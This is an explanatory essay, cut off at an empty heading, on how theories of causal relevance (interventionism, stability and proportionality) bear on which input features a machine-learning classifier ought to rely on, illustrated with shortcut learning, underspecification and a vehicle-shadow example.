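# Deciding which input features an AI system ought to rely on, using theories of causal relevance

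## Cues, targets and the example of the shadow

Machine-learning systems make predictions from inputs such as photographs, text or sensor readings, and each input has many properties that a prediction could rely on. A system that detects cars may respond to a car's outline, to the dark patch of road beneath it, or to the stretch of road where cars usually appear. Some of these properties keep working when the system moves to a new place, but others fail, often with no warning in the test results. Deciding which ones a system ought to use is partly an engineering problem and partly a question of causal relevance, that is, of whether one thing makes a difference to another or the two merely occur together.

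The largest current models still have this problem. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) documents unintended behaviour in a range of frontier and open language models and traces it to incidental correlations in the training data, such as those between a request's formatting and the type of task.

### How a classifier learns, and what the examples leave open

A classifier is a function that assigns a category to an input. Its makers do not write the function by hand. They collect examples, each a pair of an input x (an image, say) and a label y ("vehicle" or "no vehicle"), and choose a family of functions f with adjustable parameters θ. An algorithm then adjusts θ to make the average loss small:

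(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here n is the number of examples and ℓ measures how far the output is from the label. The makers then check the result on a test set, which they split off at random from the same collection as the training data. The random split means that training and test data follow the same probability distribution, so a good test score is much stronger evidence of how the system will perform on new data from that distribution than on any other data.

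The formula has no term for how the function arrives at a label. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy problem. The experimenters trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always in the other two corners. At least three rules solve the problem: go by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by location. All three give the same answers on a random test set, so the test results don't show which one the network learned. When the experimenters put the shapes in new positions, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned to go by location. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have learned that rule, so which rule a network learns depends on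 its architecture as well as its training examples.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure *underspecified* when it could return many predictors that score about equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Their simplest example is an epidemic. In the first weeks, the number of infected people grows at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the time a person stays infectious. Early case counts determine only that difference, so a β of 0.3 with a D of 10 days fits them as well as a β of 0.7 with a D of 2 days, because both give 0.2. The team found pairs of values that matched the early data identically but gave peak forecasts orders of magnitude apart.

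The same thing happens in full-sized networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same pictures, varying only the random seed. The copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about a tenth of a percentage point. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's ordinary score did not usefully predict its score on the pixelated images. Pixelation damages the whole picture, so the experiment does not show which properties each copy used, but it does show that copies with equal scores on the ordinary test can follow different rules.

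D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from another way a model can end up with an unwanted rule. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks may have carried information found nowhere else in the image, in which case a predictor that ignored them would have scored worse. In the star problem, by contrast, a network that ignores location scores no worse, because shape is enough. Which rule it learns then depends on the learner's built-in biases. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, report that learners tend to rely on whichever property is easier to learn.

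### Terms

A *cue*, or feature, is a property of the input that a system could use to make its prediction, such as a shadow in a picture or a word in a review. The *target* is what the designers want the system to predict. It may be a fact about the world, such as whether a vehicle was there, or a label that somebody assigned, such as an annotator's "vehicle" tag. If the annotator makes a mistake, the label won't match the fact.

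A system *relies* on a cue if changing the cue, with the rest of the input fixed, changes the output. Reliance is a property of the trained system, not of the data. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, notes that many attributes may correlate with the labels while the trained model exploits only some of them. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), removing the natural background and leaving the object in place lowered the accuracy of 35 image models by roughly 12 to 16 percentage points. Those models therefore rely mainly on the object and partly on the background.

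A *shortcut* is a decision rule that works on the training and test data but fails in other conditions the designers care about. The location rule for stars and moons is an example. According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), researchers still lack a unified formal definition, and the proposed definitions do disagree. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part, and defines a shortcut as reliance on the spurious part (statisticians and machine-learning researchers use the word "spurious" differently). During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks, but during deployment it carries none.

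That fits the ink marks well, but it does not seem to fit the stars and moons. Shape completely determines the label there, so location adds no information about it once the shape is known, even in training. The looser definition covers both cases, but it depends on a list of conditions that somebody cares about.

*Misgeneralization* is behaviour that fits the training data but departs from what the designers intended in new cases they wanted the system to handle. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this can happen when two settings of the parameters both do well on the training data but differ on the test data, since training may produce the wrong one. In one of their cases, they gave the language model Gopher a prompt containing ten sample dialogues about sums with two unknowns, in which the model had to ask for the missing values. When given 6 + 2,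 which has no unknowns, Gopher asked what 6 was.

An *environment* is a setting whose data have their own probability distribution. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, write P(X^e, Y^e) for the distribution in environment e, and allow environments to differ in place, time or measuring conditions. Wildlife cameras are the standard example. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of data sets for testing models under changed conditions, notes that camera sites differ in lighting, angle, vegetation and how often each animal appears, and that models do poorly at sites they were not trained on. *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* (2026) found that backgrounds and species frequencies also shift over time at a fixed site, so one camera can record data from several environments.

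A *nuisance* is a property of the input that people regard as irrelevant to the task. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), on robots that follow verbal instructions, splits what the camera records into task-relevant information U and a task-irrelevant cue Z. In training, each instruction is paired with its own cue. The test swaps the cues to see whether the robot follows the instruction or the cue. The formal definition takes the split into U and Z as given.

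### Causal graphs and interventions

Correlation has no direction, so shadows correlate with vehicles exactly as much as vehicles correlate with shadows. To express direction, researchers draw causal graphs, in which each variable is a node and an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), this means that all the other variables in the graph can be held fixed at some values where some change in X still changes Y. A missing arrow means there is no such direct influence. The graph represents a set of equations, one for each variable that has causes in the graph, which give the variable's value in terms of those causes.

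An *intervention*, written do(X = x), sets X to the value x from outside. It replaces the equation for X with "X = x" and leaves every other equation unchanged. On the graph, this removes the arrows that point into X. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of Y when we observe that X = x, while P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability of Y when we set X to x. *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) illustrates the difference with a barometer. A high reading is a reason to expect good weather, but pushing the needle up by hand has no effect on the weather.

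Observing something and intervening to produce it also have different implications when two things share a cause. In the encyclopedia's example, a potassium deficiency makes a woman called Cheryl likely to eat a banana and, separately, likely to get a migraine. She has the deficiency on 20% of days. On those days each effect has a probability of 0.9, and on other days 0.1. Learning that she ate a banana raises the probability of the deficiency from 0.2 to about 0.69, and the probability of a migraine from 0.26 to about 0.65. Making her eat a banana gives no information about her potassium, so the probability of a migraine stays at 0.26. If both effects copy the cause exactly, observing one makes the other certain, while producing one by intervention leaves the other as probable as the cause. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof of this.

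When a model's input is a picture, an experimenter can intervene on the picture or on the scene it shows. Editing a shadow out of a photograph tests whether the model relies on the shadow, while shading the actual ground tests whether the shadow affects anything else in the scene. The result of one experiment does not settle the question tested by the other.

### One shadow, three graphs

Suppose a model must determine whether a photograph contains a vehicle. Its cue is a dark patch on the ground, and it relies on this cue in the sense that editing out the patch changes its answer. The patch can be causally related to the target in quite different ways. Case C needs a different target, but the cue is still a shadow. The last two columns below concern interventions on the scene.

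| Case | Target | Graph | Does setting the shadow change the target? | Does setting the target change the shadow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Vehicle present | vehicle → shadow | No | Yes |
| B | Vehicle present | vehicle ← site → shadow | No | No |
| C | Output of a solar panel | shadow → output | Yes | No |

In case A the vehicle casts the shadow. Little light gets through the narrow gap between a car and the road, so the road underneath stays darker than its surroundings even under cloud or when the whole car is in shade. Engineers have deliberately used this shadow to detect vehicles. *MmWave Radar and Vision Fusion for Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021), a review, lists it alongside symmetry among the features available for the task. The full graph also has an arrow from the ambient light to the shadow, since there is no shadow in the dark. The model predicts the vehicle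 from the shadow, and researchers call this kind of prediction, from an effect to its cause, *anticausal prediction*. The flagpole example in philosophy of science has the same structure. A pole of height h under a sun at elevation α has a shadow of length s = h / tan α, and anyone can calculate the height from the shadow as easily as the shadow from the height, even though the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round.

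In case B, a mast at one camera site casts the shadow, and most of the photographs with vehicles happen to come from that site. The site is a common cause of the shadow, through the mast, and of the high chance of a vehicle, and no arrow joins the shadow and the vehicle. The machine-learning examples of cows on grass and camels on sand have much the same structure. Cheryl's numbers apply here too. Suppose a fifth of the pictures come from the mast site, the shadow and a vehicle each appear in 90% of the pictures there and 10% of those from elsewhere, and the two are independent at any given site. Someone who sees the shadow in a picture should then put the probability of a vehicle at 0.65. Laying a dark tarpaulin on the ground, at whichever site, leaves the probability at the overall rate of 0.26.

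The link between site and vehicles can arise in two ways, which *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls *world-induced* and *sampling-induced*. The link is world-induced if a busy road runs past the mast, and sampling-induced if traffic is the same everywhere but whoever assembled the collection kept the vehicle pictures from this site and the empty ones from the others. In both cases, a model that relies on the shadow will do well on a random test set and badly at a new site without a mast.

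Case C changes the target to the electrical output of a solar panel in the picture. A shadow across the panel blocks light from the cells and lowers the output, so the arrow runs from the cue to the target. The object casting the shadow, such as a vehicle or a mast, affects the output through the shadow. Sunlight has an arrow to both the shadow and the output, because it makes shadows crisp and raises the output. In a set of photographs, the correlation between shadow and output could therefore be weaker than the real effect of shading, or even have the opposite sign.

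A designer may not be able to tell from the training data which case they are dealing with. One can choose the numbers in A and B so that shadow and vehicle occur together equally often, and a model will then get the same test score in both. The first question is therefore when a model can legitimately rely on the shadow, and what distinguishes those cases from the ones where relying on it is an error that has not shown up yet.

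The second question is whether anyone can answer the first without *human priors*, meaning assumptions about what matters that come from people rather than from the data. Existing definitions tend to include such assumptions. Geirhos and colleagues grant that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls a correlation spurious when it involves a feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. In the paper's example, the lake in the background is a nuisance for a system meant to sort birds into land birds and water birds by their bodily characteristics. If the designers instead want the birds sorted by habitat, the lake becomes the relevant feature and the birds' characteristics become the nuisance, even though the data are the same.

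## What the interventionist theory of causation says about a cue

The interventionist theory of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003), holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, in at least some background circumstances. For example, a car causes its shadow and not the reverse, because moving the car gets rid of the shadow, but lighting up the ground beneath the car does not make the car go away.

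This definition is lenient, because X can count as a cause even if some changes in X make no difference and the relation fails in many circumstances. *Stability, Breadth and Guidance* (Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo, 2018) gives the example of a gas pedal. Pressing it causes the car to accelerate, even though this would do nothing if the pedal had come loose from the motor.

### What counts as an intervention

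Some earlier theories tied causation to human action. Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed in 1993 that A causes B when bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. But an experimenter who freely sets a barometer's needle might check the atmospheric pressure first and set the needle to match. Low readings would then still be correlated with storms, although the needle doesn't cause storms. Similarly, a doctor may freely give patients a useless drug and see them recover through the placebo effect.

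Woodward therefore defines an intervention by its causal properties. Call the process that changes X "I", and suppose we want to know whether X causes Y. In the solar-panel example (case C), X is the shade on the panel, Y is the panel's electrical output, and I could be a screen that a technician puts up. The encyclopedia lists four conditions:

1. I must be the only cause of X. The screen has to cover the whole panel, so that a nearby mast no longer affects how much of it is in shade.
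2. I must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. A screen lying flat on the glass might trap heat, and hot cells produce less power, so part of the drop in output would not be due to the shade. The placebo case violates this condition.
3. Nothing that causes I may affect Y by a route that bypasses X. If the technician puts up the screen only on hazy days, the haze lowers the output too. The experimenter who checks the pressure first makes this mistake.
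4. I must leave Y's other causes as they were, apart from those on the path from I through X to Y. The panel's tilt, for example, has to stay the same.

Woodward (1997), in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*, also requires that the intervention I not be correlated with other causes of Y, even by coincidence. If the screen happened to go up mostly on days when the panel was dusty, the comparison would be just as misleading as if the dust had prompted the technician to put it up.

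These conditions also apply to tests of a model. For example, X could be a shadow in a photograph and Y the model's output. An editor who paints out the shadow but leaves a smear violates condition 2, because the model may be responding to the smear. A change in the output would then not show that the model relies on the shadow.

The conditions use the word "cause", so the theory can't reduce causation to something non-causal. Woodward accepts this but denies that the theory is viciously circular. The technician has to know about heat, haze and tilt, but doesn't have to know in advance whether shade lowers the output. The conditions also don't mention people. A tree that falls and shades the panel can count as an intervention if its fall meets the conditions. Some interventions may even be physically impossible. There may be no way to change the moon's gravitational pull without also disturbing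 the tides by another route, but we can still use Newtonian theory to work out what would happen to the tides. To this extent, the definition of a cause does not depend on human priors.

Removing a cue and seeing no change doesn't prove that the cue has no causal role, because its effects may cancel. Shade lowers a panel's output directly, but it also cools the cells, which raises the output. Let a be the direct effect of shade on output, b its effect on temperature, and c the effect of temperature on output. In a linear model the overall effect is a + bc, so if a = −bc, the two effects cancel and no intervention on the shade alone changes the output. Real panels don't balance this exactly, but if one did, shade would not be a *total cause* of its output, in the encyclopedia's terms. It would still be a *direct cause*, because shading the panel while holding the temperature fixed would change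 the output.

### Stability

Some causal relations hold only in very special circumstances. In *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, Woodward (2006) describes Suzy shattering a bottle by throwing a rock at it. The bottle would also have shattered if she had thrown slightly later or in somewhat different weather, or if she and the bottle had both been ten feet to the right. Suppose instead that Billy has promised to throw a rock if and only if Suzy scratches her nose. She scratches it, he throws, and the bottle breaks. By the definition above, the scratch caused the shattering, but it would not have if Billy had been elsewhere or had made no promise.

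The relation between impact and shattering is more stable than the link between the scratch and the bottle, because it continues to hold in a wider range of background circumstances. Woodward makes the link between the scratch and the bottle easier to understand by breaking it into steps (the promise, the throw, the impact), each more stable than the whole.

Two causal relations can be equally strong but differ in stability. Blanchard and colleagues discuss a gene that leads its carriers to take risks. "The gene causes bungee-jumping" holds only where carriers can afford the jump and live near a place that offers it, while "the gene causes risk-taking" holds wherever there are risks to take. If all the carriers happened to live where bungee-jumping was the easiest risk to take, the two relations would be equally strong in the data, but the one about bungee-jumping would still be less stable.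 Similarly, a test score doesn't measure a cue's stability, because it measures how well the cue works in only one set of circumstances.

A correlation can also survive many changes without being causal. Woodward's example is "All the coins in my pocket are dimes". This stays true when the weather changes, but putting a penny in the pocket does not turn it into a dime. A causal relation must survive at least some interventions on the cause itself. The correlation between the mast's shadow and vehicles (case B) could likewise last for years, through all kinds of weather, and still fail as soon as somebody laid a dark tarpaulin on the ground at another site.

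A causal relation can also be stable enough to explain a vehicle's shadow but not stable enough for a detector to rely on. According to Woodward, when we judge how stable a causal relation is, we care mainly about whether the effect would still follow if the cause occurred in other circumstances, and less about whether the effect would still be absent without the cause. A vehicle detector needs both. If it relies on shadows, it misses a vehicle that casts no visible shadow at night and raises a false alarm when a tree darkens an empty road.

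### Painting out the shadow and removing the vehicle

Two changes to the real scene have different effects in the three shadow cases. Someone can remove the shadow by shining a lamp on the dark area until it matches its surroundings, or tow the vehicle away.

The lamp changes the target only in case C, where lighting the panel raises the panel's output. Towing the vehicle removes the shadow in case A but not in case B, where the mast casts the shadow. The shadow is therefore an effect of the target in A, a cause of it in C, and neither in B. If a parked van casts the shadow in case C, towing the van also raises the output. But if the technician keeps the panel dark with a screen, towing the van doesn't change the output, so the van affects the output only by shading the panel.

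These answers depend on what the target is. Suppose in case A the target is an annotator's tag rather than the vehicle itself. If somebody paints the shadow out of the photograph before the annotator sees it, the annotator may miss a dimly lit car and choose a different tag. The shadow is then a cause of the target.

Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, note that some machine-learning researchers working on classification treat categories as causes of the data, others treat the data as causes of the categories, and others mix the two. They suggest that the relation between a concept such as "bicycle" and a property such as "has wheels" may not be causal. For the vehicle detector, at least, it helps to say whether the target is the vehicle or the tag.

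### "Rely only on causes of the target"

One proposal for choosing cues is to use only causes of the target. *Causal Feature Selection for Responsible Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, favours features causally linked to the target because they tend to remain stable across domains. "Causally linked" could include effects. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) is stricter, equating causal mechanisms with those that hold across domains and anticausal ones with those specific to a domain. As a general rule, this would limit a system to the causes of its target.

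The rule gives sensible answers in two of the shadow cases. It rejects the mast's shadow as a sign of vehicles and accepts the shade on the panel as a sign of low output. But it also rejects the vehicle's own shadow, which engineers have used successfully to detect vehicles.

Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole example became a standard objection to the deductive-nomological model of explanation, whose most influential statement is Carl Hempel's, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. In this model, explaining a fact means deriving it from laws and particular conditions. A flagpole's height and the length of its shadow can each be derived from the other, so the model wrongly implies that the shadow explains the height just as well as the height explains the shadow. Interventionism accounts for the asymmetry. Sawing the top off the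 pole shortens the shadow, but shining a lamp on the tip of the shadow does nothing to the pole, even though the shadow is excellent evidence of the pole's height.

The causal connection is even less direct with the barometer, since a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both the falling reading and the storm. Woodward concludes that the reading does not explain the storm. But a sailor who sees the reading fall has good reason to head for port. The sailor needs falling readings and storms to keep occurring together, which they will as long as the instrument works and nobody tampers with the needle.

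The rule "rely only on causes" thus wrongly applies a requirement for explanation to evidence. It would rule out most perception. A photograph shows a car because light from the car reached the camera, so the car's outline, wheels and windscreen in the picture are all effects of the car, just as its shadow is. If we count facts about the scene as cues, the rule does allow some, such as the presence of a busy road, which brings vehicles to the site, but designers tend to call such background cues shortcuts.

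The rule would hamper medical diagnosis in the same way. Blanchard and colleagues mention that pregnancy, smoking and birth control pills can cause thrombosis, which can cause a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lungs. A doctor who followed the rule could ask about those risk factors but could not consider the patient's breathlessness or a lung scan, because these are effects of the embolism. If two patients were pregnant and only one was gasping for breath, the doctor would have to ignore that difference.

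The rule does make sense for someone who wants to change the target. Someone who wants more power from a solar panel has to act on something that causes its output. Changing the reading on the panel's meter would not help, even if the reading predicted the output perfectly.

### A weaker proposal: causal in either direction, and stable

A more plausible proposal accepts a cue if the cue causes the target or the target causes the cue, and if that link is stable over the relevant changes. It accepts the shadows in cases A and C and rejects the one in case B. It also accepts photographs, symptoms and scans.

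However, it rejects the barometer. No arrow connects the reading and the storm, so the graph has the same shape as in case B. The cases differ in how stable the links are. Falling pressure moves the needle wherever the instrument works, and it tends to bring bad weather in many places. The link between the mast's site and heavy traffic holds at one location. If we check the route from cue to target step by step, as Woodward does with Suzy's nose, we can accept the barometer without accepting every correlation that comes from a common cause.

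The proposal could therefore drop the demand for a one-way causal path and require only that every link in the path be stable, including links through a common cause. The mast's shadow would then be a sound reason to raise the probability of a vehicle, but only if the link between site and vehicles is world-induced and the detector will only ever work on the same mixture of sites. If the link is sampling-induced, the shadow is no use outside the collection.

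It also matters which quantity is stable. Suppose a vehicle produces a dark patch in 90% of pictures, and 5% of pictures without a vehicle contain a dark patch anyway. Where 20% of pictures contain a vehicle, Bayes' rule gives

P(vehicle | patch) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) ≈ 0.82.

On quiet roads, where only 2% of pictures contain a vehicle, the same calculation gives about 0.27. Vehicles cast shadows as before, but most dark patches are now false alarms. The inference from effect to cause can therefore change even when the causal mechanism stays the same. A system that carries over its old probabilities will be wrong, but someone who knows how common vehicles are at the new sites can correct for the difference.

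The ink marks on skin-lesion photographs are a harder case. The target affects the cue through the doctor's suspicion, and this holds as long as doctors examine patients before anyone takes the picture. A system that gives a second opinion after that examination could legitimately use the marks. But if people photograph their own skin at home, there will be no marks, and the system might treat their absence as a sign of health. The cue and the training data are the same in both uses, so whether the system ought to rely on the marks depends on which changes count as relevant.

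### Who chooses the variables and the range of changes

So far, this section has taken the variables as given. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that interventionism does not effectively constrain the choice of variables, and that it therefore cannot properly account for the idea that the relatively abstract explanations of biology or economics are sometimes the best.

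Total cholesterol is the usual example of a badly chosen variable. It is the sum of low-density cholesterol, a major risk factor for heart disease, and high-density cholesterol, which is largely harmless. The effect of raising total cholesterol on someone's heart therefore depends on which kind we raise. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* attributes this ambiguity to the variable itself, which is unsuitable as a cause and would be ambiguous even without confounding or random error. Casini and colleagues (2021) show that such variables can also lead standard causal search methods to mistaken conclusions, and propose a way to detect such variables from the data.

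"Dark patch" has a similar defect. The ground under a car may be dark because of shade or spilled oil, and towing the car removes the shade but leaves the oil. Whether towing the car removes the patch therefore has no single answer until we distinguish shade from oil.

Separating the kinds of cholesterol improves stability by adding what Blanchard and colleagues call *guidance*, which means stating a circumstance that the relation needs. They distinguish this from *breadth*, which means holding in more circumstances. The claim about low-density cholesterol holds in the same circumstances as the claim about cholesterol in general, so it is no broader, but it identifies which kind matters. True causal claims can also differ in ways other than stability. *Explanatory Autonomy* (Woodward, 2018) discusses stability together with proportionality, which concerns how much detail the description of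 a cause should contain.

Somebody also has to choose the range of changes. Blanchard and colleagues point out that comparing the stability of two relations is easy when one holds in every circumstance where the other does, and in others too, as in the gene example. But a car's shadow is a good cue by day and its headlights are a good cue by night, so neither range contains the other. To rank them, we would have to decide how much each circumstance matters. Their definition of stability already gives special weight to circumstances that people regard as salient and important, so it depends partly on human judgement.

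People who agree on the variables can still disagree about whether an intervention has taken place. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, distinguish actions in the world from interventions in a model, which are mathematical operations. A learned representation computes high-level variables, such as "shadow", from low-level data, such as pixels. Before testing a causal model of those variables, researchers have to say which actions correspond to which interventions.

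The paper illustrates the problem with a dialogue. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She predicts that if he sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but A is now always 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. He tries again, and this time A keeps its usual distribution, so she declares her model confirmed. Her model could not have failed, because she only counts an action as the right intervention if the result matches her prediction.

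Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this circularity follows from four requirements, each of which looks reasonable:

- If an action produces the distribution that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- An action cannot count as two interventions with different predicted distributions.
- Whether an action counts as a given intervention does not depend on which other interventions the modeller considers.
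- An action that creates dependencies the graph does not allow counts as no intervention at all.

Any rule that satisfies all four requirements classifies every action that changes the distribution just as Sofia does, so every causal model that fits the ordinary observations passes every test. Avoiding this result requires giving up at least one requirement. For example, the paper considers a rule that counts only *perfect* interventions, which make a variable independent of its usual causes. The experimenters can then reject a model if an action produces something that no perfect intervention could, and the paper uses the rule to reject a model in which total cholesterol affects heart disease. But if an action is a perfect intervention on one variable and an imperfect one on another, the rule can count it against a model that describes its result correctly.

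The same dispute could arise over the car. Suppose an engineer believes that shadows cause cars to be present. A colleague lights up the ground, and the shadow disappears but the car stays put. The engineer could insist that the colleague had also intervened on the car and held it in place. Measurements of the shadow and the car can't settle the dispute, but knowledge of how lamps work can.

*A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* responds to Woodward's work on the subject by arguing that scientists should justify their choice of variables by the limits of the available measurements, data and modelling techniques. A roadside camera, for example, records light but not weight. Lange and Kording go further and treat causality itself as partly subjective. They think a causal model should take the perspective of an agent with limited knowledge and abilities, and may depend on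 that agent's goals.

### The interventionist reply

Woodward agrees that goals affect which variables people choose, but denies that this makes the results subjective. Someone who only wants to predict whether vehicles are present may choose different variables from someone who wants to explain why they are there. But once each person has specified a goal, the system under study determines which variables serve it. For example, whether towing the car removes the shade doesn't depend on whether people choose to ask about shade or oil.

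Woodward makes a similar point about cases where whether X causes Y seems to depend on which variables we include. He counts X as a cause of Y, without qualification, if some set of variables, known or unknown, correctly represents it as one. If we add "blocked light" between the vehicle and the shadow, the vehicle becomes an indirect cause of the shadow instead of a direct one, but it is still a cause.

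The conditions on interventions also offer an answer to Sofia. Whether an action counts as an intervention depends on how it brings about the change, not on whether the result fits the model. The lamp counts as an intervention on the shadow because it lights the ground without moving the car, and Sofia and Omar could agree on a condition of this kind before collecting any data. This takes prior causal knowledge, and Woodward acknowledges that we must assume some causal claims are true to test others. Jørgensen and colleagues likewise suggest that scientists rely on experimental protocols, background knowledge and conventions to decide which actions count. The two views are similar here, although the paper insists that researchers should state those assumptions explicitly.

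The reply is less helpful for deciding the range of changes under which the link between vehicle and shadow must hold. Interventionism defines what it would mean for the link to hold in snow, in darkness or in another country, and experiments can test whether it does. Whether it *needs* to hold in snow depends on where people intend to use the detector, and it doesn't need to if they will use it only in an underground car park.

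## Proportionality and the right level of detail for a feature

In an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo (1992), trainers have taught a pigeon called Sophie to peck at anything red and nothing else. Somebody shows her a scarlet target, and she pecks. The target is scarlet, red and coloured, so we could describe what made her peck in at least three ways. "Red" seems the best description, because "scarlet" suggests that the exact shade mattered and "coloured" suggests that a blue target would have worked too.

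Designers must choose how much detail to include when they describe a feature. The cause of a solar panel's low output could be "the shadow of a white van", "a shadow" or "something dark". A system that learns too narrow a description will miss some cases, and one that learns too broad a description will raise false alarms. A cause is *proportional* to its effect when its description includes all the detail that makes a difference to the effect and no more.

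### Yablo's definitions

Yablo's definitions compare a candidate cause with more general and more specific versions of itself. For candidates x and y and an effect e:

- x *screens off* y from e if e would still have occurred had x occurred without y.
- x is *required* for e if no more general version of x screens it off from e.
- x is *enough* for e if x screens off all its more specific versions from e.
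- x is *proportional* to e if it is both required and enough.

These follow Yablo's 1997 formulation, as presented in the survey *Proportionality in Causation, Part I*. Touborg (2022) explains in *Relativizing proportionality to a domain of events* that scarlet fails because it is not required, and coloured fails because it is not enough.

| Description | Required? | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Scarlet | No. A crimson target is red without being scarlet, and Sophie would have pecked at it. | Yes. Any exact hue of scarlet would have worked. |
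| Red | Yes. A blue target is coloured without being red, and she would not have pecked at it. | Yes. Any shade of red would have worked. |
| Coloured | Yes. She would not have pecked at a colourless target. | No. She would not have pecked at a blue one. |

Yablo developed the idea to solve a problem about the mind. When someone winces in pain, their brain state seems sufficient to cause the wince, which leaves no causal role for the pain. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo replies that the person might still have winced if a slightly different brain state had produced the same pain. In that case, the pain screens off the brain state, much as red screens off scarlet, and is the better candidate for the wince's cause.

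In that essay, proportionality is necessary for causation, so x causes e only if x passes both tests. In 1992 Yablo had made the weaker claim that we should normally prefer the more proportional of two candidates. In his terms, a candidate that fails because it is too specific can still be *causally sufficient*, and one that fails because it is too general can still be *causally relevant*.

In 2003 he proposed a separate definition of causal relevance for properties. Suppose a bridge collapsed because a bolt snapped suddenly, and would have survived if the bolt had snapped gradually. According to the survey's second half, *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, "the bolt snapped" would pass a test based on the 2003 definition, even though it omits the suddenness. So a property can be causally relevant in this sense without being at the right level of detail.

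### Is proportionality part of causation?

If only proportional causes are causes, many ordinary causal claims are false. Thomas Bontly (2005) gives the example of Socrates, who died because he drank hemlock. Any other lethal poison would have killed him too, so "drank a lethal poison" screens off "drank hemlock". The hemlock was therefore not required, by Yablo's definitions.

The strict view also removes distinctions that people care about. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Nearly everyone agrees that her throw broke the window and his did not. But the window would have broken as long as somebody threw a rock, so "somebody threw a rock" is the proportional cause, and neither Suzy's throw nor Billy's counts as a cause.

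Touborg answers by limiting the comparison to a set of events that the context supplies. If that set does not include "drank a lethal poison", nothing in it screens off the hemlock. McDonald argues similarly in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims* that when people say hemlock killed Socrates, they take the alternative to be that he did not drink it, as though it were the only poison available. Both replies preserve the ordinary claim, but whether the hemlock counts as a cause now depends on which alternatives people have in mind.

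Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober (2012) offer a mathematical counterexample to proportionality. In it, a quantity Y depends on a quantity X, and Y is 6 when X is either 3 or 22. If X is 3, it seems true that X = 3 caused Y = 6, even though Y would also have been 6 if X had been 22.

Woodward accepts this in *Proportionality* (2021) and treats proportionality as a matter of degree, not a condition for a causal claim to be true. A claim is less proportional if it describes a dependence that does not exist (*falsity*), as "coloured" does by implying that Sophie would peck at blue, or if it leaves out a dependence that it should include (*omission*), as "scarlet" does by leaving out crimson. "X = 3 caused Y = 6" is true but omits that 22 would have had the same result.

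Woodward's 2010 version also required every change in the cause to go with a change in the effect. He dropped that requirement in his 2018 and 2021 work, so his condition no longer favours general descriptions. Christopher Hitchcock illustrates this in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* with a picture hook that can hold 20 pounds. A 32-pound picture hung on it falls. In Yablo's sense, the proportional cause is that the picture weighed more than 20 pounds. But we can also give the exact weight and add the rule that anything over 20 pounds falls. This explanation contains no falsehood and omits no dependence, so it satisfies Woodward's revised condition just as well.

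Woodward agrees but points out that the extra detail is unnecessary. For example, the pressure of a dilute gas depends almost entirely on a few large-scale quantities, such as its temperature and volume. Once we know those, we learn almost nothing more about the pressure from the positions of the individual molecules, so an explanation may include them but doesn't have to.

Bontly thinks that the preference for proportional causes comes from how people use language. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that speakers are expected to give as much information as the conversation needs and no more. Someone who says "scarlet" when "red" would do therefore implies that the shade mattered, which is misleading even if the causal claim is true. Cei Maslen (2017) objects that "scarlet" may not be the more informative word here. On some views of causation, "the red colour made her peck" implies that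 any shade of red would have worked, while "the scarlet colour made her peck" does not.

If Bontly is right, proportionality helps designers report clearly what a system responds to, but gives them no reason to make it respond to one feature rather than another. But Maslen's point suggests a reason unrelated to conversation, since a system that has learned "red" will also be right about crimson targets.

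### Scarlet or cyan, and red or tickled

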